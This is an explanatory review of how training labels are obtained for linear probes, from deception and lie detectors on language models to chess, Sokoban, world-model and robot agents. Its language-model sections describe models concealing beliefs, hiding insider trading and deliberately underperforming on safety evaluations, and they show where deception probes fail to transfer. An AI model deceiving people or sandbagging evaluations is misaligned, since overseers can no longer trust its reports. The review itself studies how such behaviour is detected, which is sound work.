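# Concept labels for probes in agents without language

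## What a probe is and how text supplies its labels

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from the internal state of a neural network. When a network processes an input, such as a sentence or a chess position, each layer computes a list of numbers that the next layer uses. These numbers, often thousands per layer, are called activations. A probe uses the activations of one layer to predict, for example, a word's part of speech or whether a reply is a lie. It learns from examples, each of which needs a label giving the value of the concept that the probe should predict.

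AI safety researchers hope to use probes to detect things that a system's behaviour can hide, such as its goal, its plan or an intention to deceive. Text provides the labels for probes on language models. A chess network or a robot controller doesn't process text, so a probe for its goal needs labels from somewhere else. Language models come first here because they show how much labelling depends on text.

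### The classifier

Most probes are linear: they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, give the general form. For a yes-or-no concept the usual choice is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant called the bias, and p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. For example, suppose a layer has only three activations, h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and a lie probe has w = (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and b = −0.5. The weighted sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.7. Adding the bias gives 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, which is the predicted probability of a lie.

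Training compares this number with the label. If the label is "lie", the penalty is −ln 0.77, or 0.26. If the label is "honest", the penalty is −ln 0.23, or 1.46, and training pushes the probe's weights the other way. The network stays fixed, so its activations are the same in both cases. The probe therefore learns whatever best separates the examples labelled "lie" from those labelled "honest", whether or not that is the concept its maker had in mind.

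### Five ways to get labels from text

The simplest labels apply to sentences. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) used an existing collection of 6,322 statements from Wikipedia, half of them altered to be false. Anyone can check these labels without examining the network. Berger's probe for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, classified unseen statements with 90 per cent accuracy, while the probes for two other small models reached 66 and 73 per cent. Berger then tried the probes on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie, and an answer that misleads without being false. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what a hippopotamus eats describes what African predators hunt. The Llama probe flagged 83.5 per cent of the lies but only 53.6 per cent of the misleading answers, which is roughly what one should expect, since its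 labels marked falsehood rather than deception. When Berger placed the same training statements inside short question-and-answer dialogues, detection of misleading answers rose to 74.2 per cent, and false alarms on honest answers fell from 22.7 to 7.2 per cent.

Paired instructions aim at the intention instead. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the standard recipe. The experimenter writes two system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Under each prompt the experimenter enters the same factual sentence as the model's reply, and the label records which prompt came before it. The recipe leaves out the activations at the last five tokens (word fragments) of the reply.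 The probe therefore sees "The blue whale is the" and stops before the sentence turns out true or false. Two inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in the concept of interest form a contrast pair. (Contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method, keeps such pairs and drops the labels.)

In role-play, a short scenario assigns the model a part, and the label records whether its response in that part is deceptive. But a model playing a part may not be contradicting anything it would otherwise assert, so some experimenters first establish what the model "believes".

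To establish what a model believes, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asks it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Separately, the benchmark puts the model under pressure to make a false statement, for instance by casting it as a company's spokesperson, and a statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree, the model has "no belief" and the example gets no lie label. A second language model extracts the claims from the answers. On 150 hand-labelled examples, the automatic verdict matched the human one 86.4 per cent of the time.

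In a test by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, this questioning supplied the labels by itself. Researchers asked the model Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each. They kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then gave all 120 the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply is false for the first 60 and true for the other 60. Because its wording never changes, the labels come entirely from the model's earlier answers.

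The fifth source of labels is the reasoning that many recent language models write out before they answer. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief that the user is female. When asked directly, such a model reasons that it knows the user's gender, then denies knowing it in its answer. They kept only runs whose reasoning clearly showed the belief, because they doubt that earlier models trained to lie believed anything contrary to what they said. If those models didn't, their labels would be wrong. They also tested two of the model types on questions that depend on the belief without asking about it, such as a translation into French where the word endings depend on the speaker's gender.

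A study can also combine these sources. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of language models that use software tools over long tasks, the labels for falsification, concealment and equivocation come from judgments of complete transcripts. Real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce, so the experimenters had another language model write matching deceptive and honest dialogues from 12 scenario templates.

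### How far the labels decide the result

The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two alternative training sets, one of paired honest and deceptive instructions and one of responses to simple role-play scenarios. It tested the probes on more realistic behaviour, including a model that conceals insider trading and a model that deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. The probes had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the threshold set so that the probe flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, it flagged 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive ones.

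When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found an error in how the released code set the threshold. The code used individual tokens pooled across conversations to set it, but then scored whole responses by their average. Correcting this cut the catch rate on the role-play test from 96 to 73.2 per cent. It did not change the AUROC, which measures how the responses are ranked and does not depend on the threshold.

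The larger problem is transfer. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of factual sentences, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, the layer for 2.7 per cent, the factual sentences for 2.5 per cent and the tokens for 0.6 per cent. When they repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0 per cent. They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than particular content. A simpler explanation is also possible. The instruction pair is the label, so replacing it changes what the probe learns to predict, while replacing the sentences changes only the material it learns from.

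They also tested whether one pair would work for every kind of deception. Across ten test sets, the standard pair reached a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Picking the best pair for each test set, from 16 written for specific kinds of deception (white lies, bluffs, concealment and so on), gave 0.797. That figure is inflated because the pairs were picked after seeing the results. In a fairer trial, on artificial test sets of known type, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 kinds. On one set, where models lie about facts under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

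A side comparison by the same experimenters makes these results relevant beyond language models. Probes trained on 80 per cent of a test set and scored on the remainder reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Quirks of each set may explain some of that, but the scores suggest that the activations held enough information to tell honest from deceptive replies, and that the standard labels had picked out a direction that only partly overlapped with that information.

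EleutherAI had the same problem during a lie-detection competition in 2026. Each of the five linear probes it re-examined afterwards did significantly worse than chance on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest replies, so guessing scores 0.5. Their paired-instruction probe fell from 0.85 on lies told on instruction to 0.52 on models trained to lie. They also trained a probe on the moment when the model answers a follow-up question asking whether it just lied, and that probe fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65.

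### What disappears without text

These experiments use text in three ways. A prompt can name the concept, so that the word "deceptive" itself helps produce the state to be labelled. Changing one word in a prompt gives a near-minimal pair. The experimenter can also question the system later, or in a separate conversation, to check whether the label was right.

An agent without language chooses actions and neither reads nor writes text. The main kinds differ in what they take in and put out:

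| System | Input | Output | Can the input name a concept? | Can one ask it questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Text | Text | Yes | Yes |
| Vision-language-action model | Camera images and a written instruction | Movements | Yes, for the instructed task | No |
| Robot policy without instructions | Camera images, joint positions | Movements | No | No |
| Game network | Board or screen | A move, often with an estimate of the result | No | No |
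| World model | Past observations, often with actions | Predicted observations | No | No |

A policy here is the network that maps an agent's observations to its actions. A world model predicts how an environment will change, and an agent can use it to simulate the effects of actions without taking them.

Near-minimal pairs are possible for all of these systems but harder to find. Moving one pawn in a chess position may also change the attacked squares, the safety of the king and the best reply. And no chess position can mean "play deceptively" the way a sentence can.

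Vision-language-action models (VLAs) fall between language models and agents without language. An experimenter can show a robot the same scene twice and tell it to pick up the red cup the first time and the blue cup the second, which gives a contrast pair as clean as any in text. But the label records only the instruction. If the robot reaches for the wrong cup, the experimenter can't ask it which one it was trying to pick up.

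### Four checks on a probe

A high score on labelled examples shows that a simple formula can recover the label from the activations. Barez and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and that the network may never use the information. Four checks narrow down what a score means, but they all rely on the labels being correct, so none can correct for labels that mark the wrong thing.

The observation baseline is a second probe of the same kind, trained on the raw input instead of the activations. It matters more for game networks than for language models because a board or a simulated room often shows the answer. Suppose a probe detects a threatened queen 95 per cent of the time from a chess network's activations and 93 per cent of the time from the bare board. The network's processing has then added very little that the probe can detect. This comparison keeps researchers from crediting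 a network with computing something that was already easy to read from its input. Barez and colleagues also recommend a comparison with random representations. An untrained copy of the network can provide these, showing how much the architecture contributes before any learning.

Control tasks test whether the probe itself has done the learning. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it, which a probe can only do by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real parts of speech and 71.2 on the random ones. They call this gap of 26 points selectivity. A larger probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. Because it could memorise the random labels so well, its score on the real ones is much weaker evidence about the network. This is the main argument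 for keeping probes linear.

For an agent that acts over time, random labels must be assigned in a way that accounts for timing. A label such as "will reach the exit" is more likely to be true late in a rollout, which is one run of the agent through its environment, so a probe could score well just by detecting how much time has passed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addressed this problem in language models by shuffling labels only among states at the same position in a sequence, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 of its probes still beat these controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead shuffled the labels of whole sequences together. On a task of tracking odd and even counts, its control probes stayed at 50 per cent, while the real probes reached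 almost 100 per cent.

Held-out environments are mazes, rooms or opponents not used to train the probe. Testing on them exposes a probe that has learned the peculiarities of a few levels, for example that the goal in the training mazes was usually near the top right corner. The split has to keep each environment entirely in the training set or the test set, because consecutive moments of one rollout are nearly identical and a random split would put them in both. The reversals that EleutherAI found on unfamiliar datasets are an example of this failure in text.

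Intervention asks whether the network uses what the probe reads. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the experimenter can delete whatever lies along it:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

In the three-number example, removing the component along w turns (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) into about (0.96, −1.35, 1.02), whose weighted sum is zero. If the network's behaviour then changes as the concept predicts, the direction mattered. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out. An experimenter can also swap the component along w between two inputs, which tests whether the direction is enough to transfer the concept from one to the other.

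Ren and colleagues, among others, can check a language model's belief by asking the model. The nearest substitute for an agent without language is intervention, and a probe that decodes well can still fail that test. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained probes to read a person's year of birth from the activations of Llama-2-7B. They then transplanted the component along the probe's direction from someone born in, say, the 1980s to someone born in the 1920s, and checked which decade the model predicted. The plain least-squares probe decoded birth years best, with an error of 0.067 against 0.251 for a probe with a penalty on large weights. But swapping along its direction left the model's prediction as far from the new decade as no intervention did, with a squared error of 13.7. Using the penalised probe's direction reduced that error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved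 by a direction fitted to the intervention itself.

Along each main axis of variation, least squares sets the weight to the activations' covariance with the label divided by their variance. An axis along which the activations hardly vary can therefore get a very large weight from a chance correlation. The penalty prevents this by adding a constant to the divisor. Emneby and colleagues accordingly advise choosing the size of the penalty by how well interventions work. In a game network or a robot policy, the experimenter can run the same test without text by swapping the component and checking whether the agent makes a different move.

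## Labels computed from the simulator or the rules of the game

A chess program or robot simulator tracks the full state of its world, including where every piece stands or the position and speed of every object. A second program can read that state and compute a concept from it, such as whether a king is in check. This produces exact labels for any number of positions or frames, without text or human judges.

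### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) labelled chess positions this way to study AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, called the value. A tree search calls the network many times to choose a move, but the probes covered only the network.

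McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that turns the network's input into a number. For example, one function returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written separate scoring functions for features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, for features such as forks, pins and isolated pawns. They computed the concepts for every position in 100,000 games from an archive of human play and removed duplicate positions. For concepts with a numerical score, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the positive and negative examples.

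The main part of the network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe for every concept, layer and saved stage of training, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. They scored the numerical concepts by

R² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the computed concept, ĉ the probe's prediction and c̄ the average of c over the test positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts they rescaled accuracy so that guessing also scores 0. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and probes for random numbers.

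The board determines these concepts completely, so no layer can contain more information about them than the input does. A layer can only put that information into a form that a linear probe can read. The probe's improvement over the observation baseline, a probe on the raw board, measures how well the layer does this.

Early in AlphaZero's training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score for a position. Their R² began to climb after 16,000 of the million training steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From step 64,000 onwards, it exceeded 0.75 after ten layers of the network. R² for many other concepts started to rise at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing fast.

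How accuracy changed across layers depended on the concept. Accuracy for "the opponent's queen is open to capture" rose over the early layers. The architecture helps to explain this, because each step of the network combines only neighbouring squares, so a bishop's reach along a diagonal takes several layers to compute. Accuracy for a threat of immediate checkmate rose through the whole network. Accuracy for Stockfish's threat and material imbalance scores peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply, so a study that probed only the last layer would have missed them. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers use these quantities and then discard them, or store them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

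The probes rarely reconstructed a concept completely. A few concepts scored near zero in every layer, and pawn concepts scored worst overall. A low score is hard to interpret because the network may not compute the concept, a sparse linear probe may be unable to read it, or the network may weight the concept's components differently from Stockfish.

McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to take the coming capture into account. The labels gave Stockfish's evaluation exactly, but AlphaZero seems to have learned a slightly different one.

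To connect the concepts with the network's output, McGrath and colleagues also ran a regression that left the activations out. It predicted AlphaZero's value from the concepts alone:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values, w holds their weights, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When c contained only differences in piece counts, the weights settled after about 128,000 steps near the piece values that beginners learn. When c contained six of Stockfish's scores, material began to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility began to matter at 32,000. Imbalance contributed almost nothing.

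This regression describes how the value varies with the concepts, but it doesn't show that the network computes the value from them. Showing that would take an intervention, which McGrath and colleagues explain is difficult in chess because changing one concept on the board can change another. For example, if a queen is shielding its own king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem but may put the network in a state that no real position produces.

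### Physical quantities in world models

Robot simulators provide the same kind of label for positions, angles and speeds. Several studies from 2026 use these labels to examine world models of the type introduced in *LeWorldModel* (2026). Such a model has an encoder, which turns a camera image into a short list of activations called a latent, and a predictor, which takes the latent and an action and predicts the next latent. Training uses no labels for cubes or joint angles. Researchers probe the latent, using the simulator's numbers as labels, to find out whether it contains this information.

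In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled 20,000 images per task and split them by trajectory. Their model is also trained to recover the robot's action from the difference between two latents. In a simple two-room maze, a linear probe's estimate of the agent's position correlated with the true position at 0.95 for the LeWorldModel baseline and 0.998 for their model. Results were more mixed on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The table shows correlations for linear probes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless, and how often a planner using each model succeeded. PLDM is an earlier world model trained with several additional objectives.

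| Quantity | LeWorldModel | Delta-JEPA | PLDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper position | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Cube position | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Joint angles | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Joint velocities | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Gripper rotation (yaw) | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.79 |
| Cube rotation (yaw) | −0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Planning success | 64% | 79% | 57% |

Most positions are easy to read from the latents, but most rotations are not. The images do show the rotations, since PLDM's latents contain them, so the other two encoders must have dropped this information or stored it in a form the probes couldn't read. Small nonlinear probes did no better on the gripper's rotation for those two models. A single image doesn't show velocity, so a probe can at best guess it from the arm's posture. PLDM had the most readable rotations but the lowest planning success, so readability is a poor guide to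 how useful a latent is for planning.

In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same gap. On this task, the correlation for gripper rotation was at most 0.11 for a model trained with the LeWorldModel method. Adding the robot's own recorded state as a training target raised it to 0.94 with a linear probe and 0.98 with a nonlinear one. The fix is useful, but the higher scores are little evidence of what a model learns from prediction alone, because training had already pushed the encoder to store what the probe later measured. Their baseline also scored 0.71 for joint angles, while Zhang and colleagues reported 0.47, so exact labels evidently don't make results comparable between training runs.

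*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to investigate why latents leave things out. A robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag (how quickly they slow down) and stiffness. Before testing any world model, Tan and colleagues used labels to train a separate network to estimate each property from the raw observations. Its R², which was 0.78 for stiffness, served as a reference for how well each property could be estimated from the observations.

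Stiffness R² was −0.01 for a world model that received images, finger position and touch but had to predict only future latents. It was 0.43 for a model that received only images but had to predict touch, and 0.50 for one that received and predicted all the signals. The training loss explains the difference. With squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome given the model's input, so knowing a property improves the prediction only if the property shifts that average. Stiffness barely affects how an object moves, but it strongly affects the peak force on the finger. A world model can therefore fail to represent a property that is plain in its input if nothing it has to predict depends on it.

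Tan and colleagues also checked whether the models' forecasts used each property. They divided the change in the forecast per unit of the property by the corresponding change in the true outcome. A score of 1 means the forecast changes as much as the true outcome does, and 0 means it does not change with the property. When objects were gliding freely, the model that received and predicted all the signals scored 1.04 for drag, although a linear probe recovered drag well below the reference. A probe could read drag almost perfectly from another model, which was trained with extra targets derived from the hidden properties, but that model wrongly forecast longer glides for objects with more drag.

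### Labels from real sensors

On a real robot, sensors measure the joint angles and the force at the wrist, and these measurements can serve as labels, with some error. No simulator records the state of the robot's surroundings, so someone has to add labels for any property the sensors don't measure.

Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026), in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, probed world models both in simulation and on recordings of a real robot. The models take point clouds, which are sets of 3D points from a depth sensor. In simulation, linear probes recovered positions with an R² of at least 0.94. The researchers then trained the same models on 1,999 recordings of a real robot under human control and probed for the gripper's state in 400 others. From the better model's latents, the probes recovered the gripper's position to within 2.1 cm, its orientation to within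 7.9 degrees and its opening to within 1.1 cm. From the other model's, they recovered the position to within 5.5 cm and hardly any information about orientation or opening. The labels for the real recordings describe only the robot itself, whereas the simulator also supplied the positions of the objects the robot handled.

Tan and colleagues also lacked labels for mass, drag and stiffness, which real recordings don't contain, so they probed for measured force instead. On new tasks, the probe's R² was 0.88 with their full model and 0.91 with an untrained copy of the network, because force was one of the inputs and passed through the random weights almost intact. Predicting the force 0.4 seconds ahead was a better test of the effect of training. The trained model scored 0.47 and the untrained one 0.38.

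### Symbolic states in a robot policy

Programs can also turn a simulator's numbers into statements such as "the bowl is on the plate". Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*. Their hand-written detector functions checked 224 statements about objects and 12 about actions in every frame of ten simulated tasks. In each task, the robot had to pick up one of two black bowls and put it on a plate. The researchers recorded five successful runs per task and trained linear probes on all 33 sets of activations, with the data split by run.

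Accuracy was above 90 per cent in most layers, but this is weak evidence. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were too alike, since most objects never moved and the destination was always the plate. They removed labels that were true in fewer than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of frames, but didn't balance the rest. If a label is true in 5 per cent of frames, a probe that always predicts "false" is 95 per cent accurate. They also didn't report an observation baseline.

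Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, avoided hand-written statements. They averaged the embeddings of the camera image, meaning the numbers that represent it as it enters OpenVLA's language-model layers, and used the change in this average as the label:

Δe = e(t + K) − e(t)

Here e(t) is the average at step t and K is the number of steps ahead. Across four groups of tasks, the best probes had a test R² of 0.09 to 0.18 one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 thirty steps ahead. They consistently beat probes given only the current embeddings, which Molinari and colleagues take as evidence of an internal world model. But much of what changes in these scenes is the robot's own arm, so a probe might succeed by picking up the arm's coming movement, even if the agent has no model of how objects behave. The label is also an unnamed list of numbers, so someone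 would still have to work out which part of it means that the mug has moved.

### Concepts that depend on the agent

A program can compute from the board whether the king is attacked, but not whether the agent means to attack the king. Suppose two chess networks face the same position, and one is preparing an attack on the king while the other is heading for a queen exchange. A program that uses only the board must give both the same label, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

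One can test a proposed label by asking whether the correct label could change if a different agent were in the same state with the same history. If it couldn't, the label is a state concept, written c(s), where s is the full state of the world. Otherwise, the concept also depends on the agent's policy π and has the form c(s, π).

AlphaZero's network is fixed once training ends, so its output is also a function of the board, and the definition that McGrath and colleagues use would technically admit "the move this network ranks highest" as a concept. In practice, this label differs from those based on the simulator or the rules, because nobody can write a program that computes it without running the agent.

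| Label | What the program needs | Could it change with the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| White can capture the queen | The board and the rules | No |
| Stockfish's total score | The board and its programmers' scoring rules | No |
| Stiffness of an object | The simulator's hidden settings | No |
| The robot should move towards the plate | The scene, the task and the designer's plan | No |
| A capture happens on the next move | A record of the game | Yes |
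| The agent means to attack the king | Unknown | Yes |

The capture label is an exception in McGrath and colleagues' list. The board determines whether a capture is possible on a given square, but whether it happened comes from the game record. The games were between humans, so the label records a human player's choice, and AlphaZero might have chosen differently.

Stockfish's score and the robot's "should" labels are also state concepts, but they depend on a designer's judgement of how much a threat is worth or which object the arm should approach next. Designers also choose which concepts to program, which is one reason McGrath and colleagues added an unsupervised factorisation of AlphaZero's activations.

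The label "should move towards" is the easiest to mistake for a label of intention. Lu and colleagues' detectors apply it to the bowl until the gripper closes on it, and then to the plate. Because they kept only successful runs, the robot's behaviour broadly matched the designer's plan, and a probe trained on these labels could have learned either the behaviour or the plan. If the arm reached for the wrong bowl, the detector would still mark the correct one. Finding out which the probe learned requires runs that depart from the plan, with labels that record what the robot actually did.

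## Labels taken from what the agent does next

A label for an agent's plan has to depend on the agent as well as on the board, and the easiest evidence about the agent is its later behaviour. The experimenter records the activations at every step and lets the rollout finish. A program then goes back over the record and labels each step with something the agent did afterwards:

y(t) = f(a(t), s(t+1), a(t+1), …, s(T))

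Here s is the state of the world, a is the agent's action, T is the last step and f is the program that computes the label. The probe has to predict y(t), called a hindsight label, from the activations at time t alone.

Suppose an agent leaves a maze by the north exit at step 40. Every earlier step gets the label "north", including step 5, when the agent was still in a corridor that leads to both exits. If a probe can predict the exit from the activations at step 5 in new mazes, the network held information about a turn the agent had not yet taken.

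Hindsight labels need no text and no human judges. Two agents in the same position also get different labels if they go on to behave differently. But the labels record what happened, whether or not the agent was aiming for it. If a robot arm reaches for a cup and knocks over a bottle, the record shows a moved bottle. (Researchers have also labelled whole rollouts of OpenVLA in this way, by the executed goal, meaning the goal condition that the robot in fact reached.)

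### Planned routes in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. It can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there and the level becomes unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error. "Model-free" means the agent has no separate world model for trying out moves. Its network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the grid, and updates them three times before each action.

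Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would keep track of the direction from which it will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Both concepts have five classes: up, down, left, right and never. For example, if the agent steps onto a square from the left at step 12 and doesn't come back, the square's label is "left" until then and "never" afterwards.

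They trained the probes on 3,000 rollouts and tested them on 1,000 others, from different levels. The smallest probe reads only the 32 activations of the square in question, in one layer, so it has 160 weights for the five classes. A larger version also reads the eight neighbouring squares. Because most squares have the label "never", Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead of accuracy. For each class,

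F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are right, and R is the share of the true cases that it finds. Macro F1 is the plain average over the classes. A probe that always predicts "never" scores zero on the other four, so its macro F1 can't exceed 0.2.

On both concepts, the activation probes scored far higher than the observation baseline, which used the same squares of the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares helped the baseline a lot and the activation probes very little, so the network seems to store each square's label at that square. The baseline used at most nine squares, while a box's route depends on walls and targets across the board. Its low score shows that the network had combined information from distant squares, which both a plan and a good guess about the usual routes would require.

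The way the predictions changed over time is more telling. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, its network got 15 extra updates, and the probes' macro F1 rose with these updates. Bush and colleagues also drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, which formed paths that grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The agent sometimes dropped a blocked path for a longer one. They compare this to a search that works from both ends at once, based on examples they inspected by eye.

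They then tested whether the agent uses these representations, by adding a probe's weights for a class to the activations of a square:

h′ = h + w(class)

For this they built levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 of them the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in another 200 it had to push a box to a target. They added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random weights of similar size.

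| Layer changed | Long walk, probe weights | Long walk, random weights | Long push, probe weights | Long push, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights sent the agent the long way in about 30 per cent of the walking levels. The success rates with the probe's weights are much higher. However, Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" change at every step, so they may have been steering the agent continuously rather than giving it a new plan to keep. In the examples they show, the rest of the decoded route changes too, which is some evidence for a new plan.

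### The same labels on harder levels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network and used nearly the same labels. They tested it on levels that an agent can't solve by greedily pushing the nearest box. Their probe for box directions predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy.

They also used a more careful intervention, which changes the activations only as much as necessary to bring the probe's output up to a chosen value α:

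h′ = h + max(0, α − h · w) w / ‖w‖²

If the output is already above α, nothing changes. They applied this at single steps of ordinary play and counted how often the agent's behaviour changed to match. The agent tended not to follow changes that would have pushed a box where it couldn't retrieve it. The last column therefore counts a success if any of the alternative directions worked.

| What the probe predicts | F1 (out of 100) | Behaviour changed to match | Changed for at least one alternative |
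|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push, per square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next step, per square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The second and third rows show a risk of hindsight labels. The probes predict the agent's steps and its next box fairly well, but changing the activations they read hardly affects the agent. A likely reason is that the planned pushes largely determine where the agent has to walk. The network would then compute the walk from the pushes, so changing only the representation of the walk would leave the planned pushes unchanged.

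Bush and colleagues got success rates above 90 per cent for walking in a very different test, so their results don't necessarily conflict with these. They changed several squares at once, in simple levels that the agent could solve by either route. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the agent or box was, and they suspect that the unchanged squares still contradicted the edit. In most cases, when they stopped intervening to support a bad plan, the agent found and followed a better one.

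The two groups agree that the network represents a plan and acts on it. They disagree about search, which Taufeeque and colleagues define as generating several plans, estimating the outcome of each and choosing the best. They looked for an estimate of each plan's value in the activations and didn't find one. They also checked whether extra thinking time helps most on levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine many positions, and found no correlation. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network improves one plan by rules of thumb. The hindsight labels can't show whether the network searches, because they mark only the route the agent took, not any it rejected.

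### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program similar to AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether the program's network looks ahead without tree search. The network has 15 layers and, like the Sokoban agent's network, has separate activations for each square.

Jenner and colleagues took their labels from a database of chess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and an annotated best line for both players. They removed the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve and kept 22,500 that Leela did solve. Because Leela solved these puzzles, the annotated line probably gives the moves it would play if the game went on, so the line is a substitute for a hindsight label. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the solver's second.

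The probe takes the square where the first move lands, t₁, and scores every square y as a possible landing square for the third move:

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t₁)) + c

U and V are learned matrices, c is a constant, and h(y) holds the activations of square y. The probe picked the right square with 92 per cent accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

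To test whether Leela uses this information, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, copying the activations for the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any of the squares without a special role averaged 0.55. They also set to zero a single attention weight, a number that controls how much information flows from the third move's square to the first move's. This reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

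Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead and don't claim that it is search, since they followed one line per puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares several lines. Critics have argued that Leela may only recognise patterns that span several moves. In one of the puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and a rook gives checkmate from h4. A network that had memorised this kind of attack would also need to represent that the rook can reach h4, so the probe and the copying experiment would give much the same results even though the network never worked through the moves in order.

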